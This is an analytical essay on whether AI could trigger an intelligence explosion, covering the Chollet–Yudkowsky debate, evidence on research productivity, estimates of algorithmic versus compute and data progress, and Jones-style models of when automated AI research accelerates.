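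The essay's central claim is that no individual human could build an AI more intelligent than a human, but that a civilisation of billions of people does it over many generations, using books, computers and mathematics. Chollet expected future AI systems to contribute to that process in the same way. Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go in 2017. People had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, but AlphaGo Zero started with none of their games and became far better than any human after playing against itself for three days.

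AlphaGo Zero refutes the general claim that no single system can overtake what a civilisation has accumulated. But Go has fixed rules, so a program can play millions of games against itself and know for certain who won. Researchers with an idea for training AI models have to try it on real chips, and results from a small test may not hold for a large model. How much of AI research resembles Go is an empirical question that this example doesn't settle.

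Yudkowsky also cited a 1999 chess match in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. Yudkowsky took the result as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently because speech is slow. But Kasparov had learned from the same chess culture as his opponents, so the match compares two ways of organising thought and doesn't test what a mind can do without a civilisation behind it.

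Chollet wrote that our brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In reply, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 50, since the researchers would have to rely on smaller, quicker experiments. He also guessed that making the computers 1,000 times faster instead would speed up progress by a factor of 5 at most. So Yudkowsky also expected a shortage of other inputs to waste most of the extra thinking. A factor of 50 would still fit a year of progress into about a week, while a factor of 2 would make Chollet nearly right.

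Chollet's last argument was that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. Better factory robots help to make better factory robots, and richer investors have more to invest, but he thought such systems grow linearly or along an S-shaped curve. He also thought physics advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has plainly grown exponentially. That is a good answer to Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, but steady exponential growth is not an explosion either. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear and blamed human bureaucracies, but he offered no evidence that they were the cause.

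### Tools that improve tools

Engineers have used machines to design better machines for decades. In 2010 the software engineer Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes, gave the example of the chipmaker Intel, whose engineers use computers to design its next chips. Faster chips give them faster computers, which run more detailed simulations and do more of the design work. This is a feedback loop, and Naam was willing to call Intel a self-improving superintelligence because its people and computers together can do what no individual can. But Intel did not take off, and its percentage growth slowed as it got bigger, as did Google's.

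The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in a 2021 *New Yorker* essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. One of his examples was the compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions for a chip. Some compilers also make the programs they translate run faster. A compiler is itself a program, so a programmer can use it to translate its own code and get a faster compiler. Repeating this achieves nothing, because the same code produces the same instructions. Any further improvement has to come from a person with a new idea about compiling. Chiang added that people, despite their general intelligence, have shown no ability to make themselves smarter without limit. As de Vries reports in *Until Its Time Comes*, Chiang thought recursive self-improvement happens in human civilisation as a whole, much as Chollet had.

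Both examples leave the designing to people. A compiler has to preserve what a program does, so it can't replace the program's method with a better one. An AI that does research would supply the new idea, which is the step missing from the compiler's loop. People also can't edit or copy their own brains, while engineers can do both to a computer program.

Suppose Intel takes 100 weeks to design a chip, with engineers thinking for 60 weeks and computers running simulations for the other 40. Infinitely fast computers would cut the total to 60 weeks, and no later improvement in chips could cut it further, because the engineers would think no faster than before. If machines took over the thinking as well, a faster chip would shorten all 100 weeks. Naam's example is therefore good evidence that machines that assist designers need not cause an explosion, but weak evidence about machines that replace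 them.

Vinding answers that something else would then hold the process back. Even with a million times as many agents writing software, he argues, progress would soon depend on producing hardware and energy, and therefore on the whole economy. On this view, intelligence can explode only if the economy can. The argument is persuasive for any take-off that needs new factories and power stations, but less so for a software intelligence explosion, in which better programs run on existing chips. Only obstacles within research itself, such as too few chips for experiments or a shortage of good ideas, could hold back that kind of explosion.

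### Are good ideas getting harder to find?

Economists have measured whether ideas are getting scarcer. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treated the growth rate of a technology as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

They estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by a researcher's wage. If a field improves by 5% a year with 100 researchers and later needs 1,000 to improve at the same rate, its research productivity has fallen tenfold.

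Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews the other cases. Research on corn and soybeans grew sixfold on a broad measure and more than twentyfold on a narrow one, while yields grew no faster. Medical researchers needed more and more clinical trials and publications to save a given number of years of life. Research productivity also fell at most US companies, measured by sales growth per researcher, and has fallen across the whole US economy since the 1930s. Other economists found the same decline among companies in Germany and China, and a thesis on machine learning found that a tenfold increase in researchers had produced no visible speed-up. But wheat and cotton yields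 kept growing for long periods with roughly constant research, and some medical research became more productive before 1990.

Lecture slides on the paper, also called *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find*, give a 347-fold fall in research productivity for Intel alone. This figure probably exaggerates the decline, since Intel was tiny in 1971 and could rely on research done elsewhere. Still, Intel, which Naam chose as his example of self-improvement, needed vastly more researchers to keep improving at the same rate.

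One objection is that the fields changed their goals. Crop scientists also work on resistance to pests and drought, which may not show up in yields. Clancy grants this but doubts that it is enough to explain the apparent fall in research productivity. For chip research to be as productive as ever, the share devoted to fitting in more transistors would need to have fallen from 100% to about 5%.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious objection. Bloom and colleagues often inferred a shortage of ideas from slow economic growth, which has many other causes. Fort and colleagues instead counted the patents of US companies and found that patents per research dollar rose from 1977 to 2017. The result also held for patents cited by other companies and for breakthrough patents. A company that increased its research spending by 10%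 could expect about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more at the end. The link between a company's patents and its productivity did not weaken, but growth from other sources slowed.

Patents cover only some ideas, and the paper's result is about companies in general. It doesn't undermine the figure for chips, because Bloom and colleagues measured progress there by counting transistors rather than by economic growth. For AI, too, the relevant measure is how much improvement a given amount of research yields, however many ideas it takes. Fort and colleagues also cite work suggesting that part of the decline comes from who becomes a researcher. As a field expands, it draws in people who are less suited to research, so output per head falls even if ideas are as easy to find as before. Adding identical copies of a good AI researcher would not lower output per head in this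 way.

Progress need not slow down even where ideas clearly get harder to find, as the essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues. Transistor counts on chips, for example, doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each doubling required only about 14% more researchers than the last to keep the same pace. If the chips themselves did the research, so that doubling the transistors doubled the research effort, that effort would grow by 100% each time instead of the 14% needed, and each doubling would arrive sooner than the one before.

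The result for corn is the opposite. Yields in Iowa a little more than doubled between 1963 and 2020, while research effort rose at least sixfold over much of that time. If doubling yields had also doubled research effort, that effort would have fallen far short of what the next doubling required, and progress would have slowed.

The calculation for chips assumes that twice as many transistors could do twice as much research and that nobody has to wait for factories or experiments, so it isn't a forecast. But it does show that falling research productivity can't settle the question alone. The answer also depends on how steeply the difficulty rises and how much each improvement adds to the research effort. In the past, improvements added rather little because, as Clancy points out, better technology gave researchers better equipment but didn't produce more researchers.

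### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad makes these findings part of a broader case against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come near the human level, and his five objections are all about growth.

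In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that fast growth in the past is not enough. A famous 1960 model of world population fitted the historical data and projected an infinite number of people by 2026, but there are now about eight billion. This is a good warning against extending a curve, and anyone predicting a thousandfold increase should bear the burden of proof. The argument is much weaker against a more modest claim, such as that AI research might run several times faster for a few years.

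His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. Between the 1950s and the 2000s, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty to less than one. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same trouble, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in who is working on it. He is probably right. But he defines diminishing productivity as a *fixed* amount of research yielding less and less, and in the loop that Good described, the amount of research is not fixed. The comparison of chips and corn applies here. Thorstad shows that diminishing productivity works against acceleration, but not that it is strong enough to prevent it.

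Bottlenecks are the third obstacle. If nine-tenths of a process's running time can shrink to nothing and the remaining tenth can't shrink at all, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Thorstad concludes that a single component that is hard to improve could delay self-improvement. Yudkowsky had already argued, in MIRI's reply to Chollet, that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is how the world economy has kept growing. Neither point settles the matter in general, because the outcome depends on which components are hard to improve and how large they are. Even a tenfold speed-up would be dramatic while it lasted.

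Thorstad also points to physical and financial constraints. Transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. No growth continues forever, as nearly all defenders of the ladder picture accept. The dispute is about how far above human ability the limits lie. The difficulty of sustaining Moore's law is only indirect evidence about that, since better software can raise capability on the same chips.

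The remaining reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

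This evidence depends heavily on the choice of scale. The study measured chess and Go in Elo points, which make exponential growth in the odds of winning look linear. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon has since grown exponentially, although the choice of scale may explain much of that too. The rest of the argument is still important, because a thousandfold increase in some input, such as chips, does not amount to a thousandfold increase in the ability to design AI, and defenders of an explosion have sometimes written as if it did.

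Thorstad's criticism of specific arguments is stronger than his general reasons. He objects to Chalmers's argument because Turing succeeded at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, and they did not design computers.

Against Bostrom, he disputes the reading of Moore's law. To get growth to infinity in finite time, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as a system improves, so that R = 1/I. If the system's own effort O also grows in proportion to I, his equation becomes:

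dI/dt = O / R ∝ I × I = I²

Each doubling then takes half as long as the last. Bostrom argued for falling recalcitrance by supposing that capability had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which he thought was broadly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that transistors are not intelligence, and that effort was far from constant, since the number of researchers had grown 18-fold. This refutes the historical argument for falling recalcitrance. An explosion could still happen with rising recalcitrance if effort rose faster, but its defenders would need other evidence.

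### Will the next leap be social?

Good, Chalmers and most of their critics discuss a machine that designs another machine. Evans and colleagues, all members of a research team at Google, think this picture of a single mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. They expect that, if earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, the next will come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents. They compare the growth of this intelligence to that of a city.

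Part of the essay's evidence comes from a study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning often read like a debate, with different points of view questioning and correcting one another, although nobody had trained the models to do this. Strengthening this conversational style improved the models' accuracy on hard problems. In related experiments, rewarding a model only for correct answers made its reasoning more conversational. The essay also describes agents that copy themselves when they meet a difficult problem, divide the work among the copies and merge the results.

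Holme (2026), an admirer of Evans, complains in a friendly criticism, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, that leading scientific journals readily promote the AI industry's story of an approaching collective superintelligence. The evidence also has a problem, because the voices in a model's reasoning all come from the same network with the same training and may share blind spots that a real group of people would not. Debate inside a model may be an effective way of thinking without making the model a society in the way a city is.

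Even if the essay is right about the form of the next leap, we can infer little from that about its speed. Yudkowsky wrote in MIRI's reply to Chollet that it hardly matters whether a system consists of one agent or a hundred, as long as it acts coherently. A company could run a million copies of a model as an organised research department, have them design the next model, and then staff the department with copies of that model. Each rung of the ladder would be an organisation, and the same questions about returns would apply.

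Past social leaps were not necessarily gradual either. Vinding, who is sceptical of an intelligence explosion, accepts that the growth rate of the world economy has risen rapidly at certain times. Human culture also spreads slowly because every child has to learn it from the beginning, whereas a copy of an AI agent starts with everything the original had learned. Evans and colleagues expect people to keep a place in the new societies of agents. If the work needed people, their pace would limit its speed, but the essay gives no reason why AI research in particular would go on needing them.

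## Has AI progress so far come from better designs, more computing power or more data?

Each generation of AI models has outperformed the one before, as we would expect from the ladder picture, but developers also trained each generation with far more computing power and better data. If most past gains came from these inputs, the ladder picture describes past progress poorly, though it could still describe future progress.

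### Subtracting the computing power

Nobody can observe algorithmic progress directly, so researchers measure what is left over once they have accounted for growth in training compute. They start from a scaling law, an equation fitted to many models that predicts performance from the resources that went into training. The best-known form is:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are fitted constants. Increasing N and D shrinks the last two terms but not E, the error that would remain however large N and D became. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so researchers can also plot performance against compute.

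Suppose that with the methods of 2022, a model trained with 10^23 operations scores 50 on some test, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. A year later, a company trains a model with 10^24 operations. It scores 65, while the old methods would have given it 60. To reach 65 with the old methods, the company would have needed 10^24.5 operations, or about 3.2 × 10^24. It therefore got 3.2 times as much out of each operation. Researchers usually call this factor algorithmic progress. Effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by this factor, rose 32-fold. On a logarithmic scale, two-thirds of that increase came from more computing power and one-third from everything else.

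Economists measure productivity in much the same way, as the growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. Both methods share a weakness, because the remainder includes whatever the researcher left out. For AI models, the remainder includes better training text and errors in the compute estimates as well as better designs.

### Why the estimates differ

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this method to more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), a nearly threefold gain each year. Between 2014 and 2023, these gains would compound to about 22,000-fold, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. On these figures, compute accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth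 in effective compute. In a second calculation, which averaged each factor's contribution across different starting points, compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement in performance.

Those figures are now old, and they cover only pretraining. For the whole process, including post-training, Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of 3.5 times a year by Whitfill and colleagues (2025). In a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 study, gave a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 2 and 50.

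The estimates differ partly because they cover different things, but the choice of method matters at least as much. One simple method is to pick a level of performance and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls, but few models sit at any one level. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extending that gain over a year gives an implausible 5^12, or about 244 million times. The paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index used three different methods and produced central estimates of 6, 10 and 20 times a year.

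Statistical models avoid absurd results like the GPT-5 one but depend on their assumptions. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If the companies with the most chips also have the best methods, the fit can't separate the two advantages. Parker Whitfill raised this criticism, and Ho called it potentially devastating because the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

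Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, and argues that they measure different things. The first two measure the cost of training a model, while the third measures the cost of running one.

### Innovations that pay off at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the factor of 22,000 by experiment. The biggest change in the period was the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. An LSTM is a type of network that reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward. The Transformer, introduced in 2017 and now used in nearly all language models, compares the pieces with one another directly.

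Gundlach and colleagues first took a small modern Transformer and swapped out one component at a time, such as the rule for adjusting the weights or the way the network keeps track of word order. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same performance. Most changes altered the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM (an older design) with the Transformer, gave 21.7, but all the changes together yielded only 7.9 because the improvements partly overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces and "mixture of experts" (a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text) brought the total to about 76, leaving a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

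They found much of the missing factor by training the networks at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, and by extrapolation even an early Transformer would have been 352 times as efficient as an LSTM at 2023 compute levels. The smaller refinements since 2017 were worth about the same at every size, since a Transformer with them and one without them improved at nearly the same rate when given more compute.

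The other innovation that depended on scale was a better way to divide compute between a larger network and more text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the network. Two years later, a DeepMind team found that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The change makes little difference to a small training run, but Gundlach and colleagues calculated a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 levels of compute, assuming that developers had been following the earlier advice.

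Together, the innovations could account for a gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent innovations supplied 88% of that gain, and the move to the Transformer alone supplied 72%. Most of the gain therefore came from one rare leap, which does not look much like the steady series of steps in the ladder picture. A developer training small models with 10^16 operations might have gained only a factor of 20 from the period's advances, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give in ten years.

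This undermines the usual subtraction, which assumes that a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. Suppose a company trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and changes only the amount of compute. Its algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Anyone who uses the LSTM as the baseline will therefore report rapid algorithmic progress, even though the algorithm has not changed.

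The exact numbers are uncertain because the results are extrapolated to 2023 models that used about 100,000 times more compute than the largest LSTM runs, and because a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The two innovations still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling by 25% in either direction. They may even have understated the effect, because they assumed that mixture of experts gives a twofold advantage at any size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which that advantage rose with compute, reaching 7 times in one and 20 times in the other.

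The factor of 352 required both the Transformer and the chips to train it at scale, so there is no uniquely correct way to split it between them, and it can't all be credited to compute.

### What if better algorithms need more chips?

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what is at stake. The conventional model is C = A·T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Their alternative is:

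C = min(A,T)·T

Here the available compute limits how much an algorithm can achieve. The table shows the results of each formula when A and T start at 10.

| Change | A | T | A·T | min(A,T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Better algorithms only | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| More compute only | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If algorithms and compute improved together in the past, as in the last row, both formulas fit the record equally well. But if algorithms improve and compute does not, capability rises tenfold under the conventional formula and doesn't rise at all under the alternative.

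Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because companies kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips had been fixed, researchers would have had more reason to look for ways to get the most out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The experiments on LSTMs and Transformers can't rule this out, so they leave open whether automated research could keep advancing on a fixed stock of chips.

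More compute can also make a good idea easier to find. Forethought points out that at 2026 scale, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, whereas at small scale, careful tuning of the LSTM might hide the difference. Some of what looks like researchers' better judgement may therefore come from larger experiments.

### How much of the progress was data?

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that compute doesn't explain. Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions generated by other models. Llama 2 would probably do better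 on questions about obscure old forum posts, but nobody tests models on those.

Developers also spend heavily on data. By Millidge's account, Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, much of it from AI companies that wanted doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge admitted having no detailed evidence for the overall claim, and proposed testing it by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute.

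For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, chose a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two. At 10^19 operations, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and six years of better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of these separate gains. As in the component tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the gains didn't fully multiply. The newest recipe with the newest data improved on the 2019 pair by about 15-fold, or 1.57 times a year, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold.

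The result supports Millidge, but only for very small models. Epoch AI puts the training run for Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 million times as many as the test used. Patel and Han think careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything useful. They also argue that better model designs helped mainly by making enormous training runs possible, since large networks tend to become unstable or run out of memory. A small-scale test can't measure that benefit.

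Training data can also come from other AI models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the compute used to train that model. Ho notes that researchers usually count only the smaller model's compute, which makes distillation look like a huge gain in efficiency. One AI model does help make another here, but the new model is typically a cheaper version of the original rather than the more capable successor that the ladder picture describes.

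### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the form of post-training in which a program scores the model's attempts, is hard to classify as purely design, compute or data. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, all the gains in its main models came from post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning.

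Getting the method to work was an algorithmic advance. The method also requires a new kind of data, so developers have to build large collections of tasks with automatic checks, including close copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb on which a model can practise. It depends on earlier scaling too, because training has nothing to strengthen if a model never solves a problem. Millidge thinks the method began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to succeed some of the time. Forethought suspects that the method's benefits grow with scale but found no conclusive measurements.

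These gains helped progress continue while growth in pretraining compute paused. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

An AI-driven feedback loop may still be possible if progress relies on data, because models can write practice problems and build the programs that check the answers. Patel and Han report a suggestion by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in web data came from changes that automated researchers could test by training on different selections and comparing the results. If making better data counts as part of designing a successor, AI could do much of the work without inventing a replacement for the Transformer.

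### How much is left for design?

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly than that since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

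Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if companies use more of their chips for a single run or train for longer. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects runs of more than about nine months to be a poor use of money, and runs would reach that length around 2027 if the trend continues.

These rates allow a rough estimate of design's share of progress. If compute grows fivefold a year and everything else adds a factor of 3, compute supplies about 59% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If everything else adds a factor of 10, compute supplies 41%. If two-thirds of the remainder comes from data, as in Patel and Han's experiment, better designs and training methods supply between 14% and 20% of the total. The estimate is rough because it applies a result from tiny models to the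 largest ones and treats innovations that depend on scale as if they were independent of it.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) also found that computing power explained most of the top model's performance, with its share rising from 77% in October 2022 to 88% in March 2025. The paper compared 809 models released over that period on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while progress shared by all developers had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

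Below the frontier, better methods mattered much more. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold. Some developers also used compute far more efficiently than others, which supports Whitfill's objection to treating them all as equally good. But the study ends before much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning, and it calculates compute with the standard formula for pretraining.

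Even the share of progress that came from better designs was mostly the work of people, who invented the Transformer and worked out how to divide compute between model size and training data. Earlier AI systems supplied some useful tools and, later, a growing amount of training data. For most of this history, the ladder picture is therefore right that AI systems became more capable but wrong about the main cause.

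The source of AI progress may be changing. According to Globaia, METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason.

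## How large must the returns on research be for progress to accelerate?

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, progress could settle at a faster pace or keep accelerating. It keeps accelerating only if each improvement adds more to the research effort than the next improvement requires. Most recent attempts to work out when this happens start from an equation the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress across the economy.

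### Jones's equation

Applied to AI, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and the left-hand side is how much A rises per unit of time, such as a month. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that represents each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, since 2^0.6 is about 1.52.

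The other exponent, β (beta), describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is easier to understand after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

With β = 0.5, a fourfold rise in A doubles the denominator, so the same researchers achieve half the growth rate. A team that improved efficiency by 10% a month would now improve it by 5%. Its absolute monthly gain still doubles, since 10% of 100 is 10 and 5% of 400 is 20, but the percentage gain keeps falling as A rises.

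With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate therefore falls whenever β is above 0. Jones suggested that technology had kept growing exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown too. Suppose that λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and the number of researchers doubles every year. The top of the fraction then rises by a factor of 2^0.6 a year. The growth rate stays constant if the bottom rises by the same factor, which happens when A doubles 1.2 times a year. This number is the returns to research effort, r:

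r = λ/β = 0.6/0.5 = 1.2

If the number of researchers doubles every year, so does cumulative research effort. That is why r is also the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate r before AI has taken over any of the work, by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort.

### When AI does all the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If AI systems become twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many of them, so:

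L = C × A

C now stands for the computing power available for running AI researchers, rather than for capability as in the formulas for past progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large such a workforce might be. OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens per run, with runs lasting up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives 20 million AI researchers, uncertain by about a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that a system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

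Putting C × A in place of L in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Everything in front of the last A is constant, so whether progress accelerates depends on the growth exponent, 1+λ−β. If the exponent equals 1, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every month. As A rises, that percentage rises if the exponent is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The exponent is above 1 when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r is above 1.

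Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β.

Progress accelerates as long as each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the last. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first doubling takes 2 papers, and therefore 2 months, after which the same chips can run two copies of the AI. If ideas get harder to find so quickly that the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, two copies need 3 months for the second and four copies need 4.5 months for the third, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers, ideas are also getting harder to find, but the two copies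 finish in 1.5 months. With the same rise in difficulty, every later doubling then takes 75% as long as the one before.

In the accelerating case, the doubling times of 2 months, 1.5 months and so on never add up to more than 8 months, so efficiency becomes infinite after 8 months. The same happens in Jones's equation whenever the growth exponent is above 1. Chan and colleagues think the mathematics stops describing the world there, because researchers have to solve some problems one after another and chips can only run so fast. Real AI systems also improve in discrete steps, each of which takes time.

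### Why r above 1 need not mean fast acceleration

Suppose that β = 0.5 and that the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months. The table compares three values of λ.

| | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.933 | 1 | 1.072 |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
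| First ten doublings together | 45 months | 60 months | 84 months |

Ten doublings, which make AI about a thousand times as efficient, take less than four years with r = 1.2 and seven years with r = 0.8. The difference would be hard to see early on, since the first three doublings take about 17 months with r = 1.2 and 19 months with r = 0.8.

Even with r = 1.2, progress accelerates slowly. Its pace doubles after ten doublings of efficiency and becomes ten times faster after about 33, when efficiency is roughly ten billion times higher. Ho and colleagues estimated that language models gained 22,000-fold in efficiency between 2014 and 2023, which is about 14 doublings. Software efficiency might reach its limits long before progress was ten times faster.

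How quickly progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, so reporting only their ratio, r, leaves this out. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is 1.2 and a tenfold faster pace takes 66 doublings. With λ = 1 and β = 0.83, r is still 1.2, but a tenfold faster pace takes only 20 doublings.

Chan and colleagues work through a much faster case. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of earlier estimates for three areas of AI research. With a difference of 0.39, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times faster after 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches that pace in about 17 months. A year of progress at today's rate then takes five weeks.

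A λ of 1.40 is odd, however, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though λ is supposed to account for duplicated work. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months. That would still be extremely fast, but the result depends heavily on λ, which cannot be inferred from the threshold.

Progress can also be fast when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider an r of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month. Progress then slows, with the next four doublings taking 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. For the first year or so, the speed of progress when full automation arrives may matter more than whether r is above 1.

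The threshold also assumes that the stock of chips stays fixed, which Eth and Davidson think is unlikely. If companies keep adding chips, the AI workforce grows through added compute as well as through better efficiency. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5 in Jones's equation, progress then settles into a steady pace, with efficiency doubling four times for every doubling of compute. That growth could be rapid, but it would not be self-sustaining because it depends on the new chips.

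### Loops with several steps

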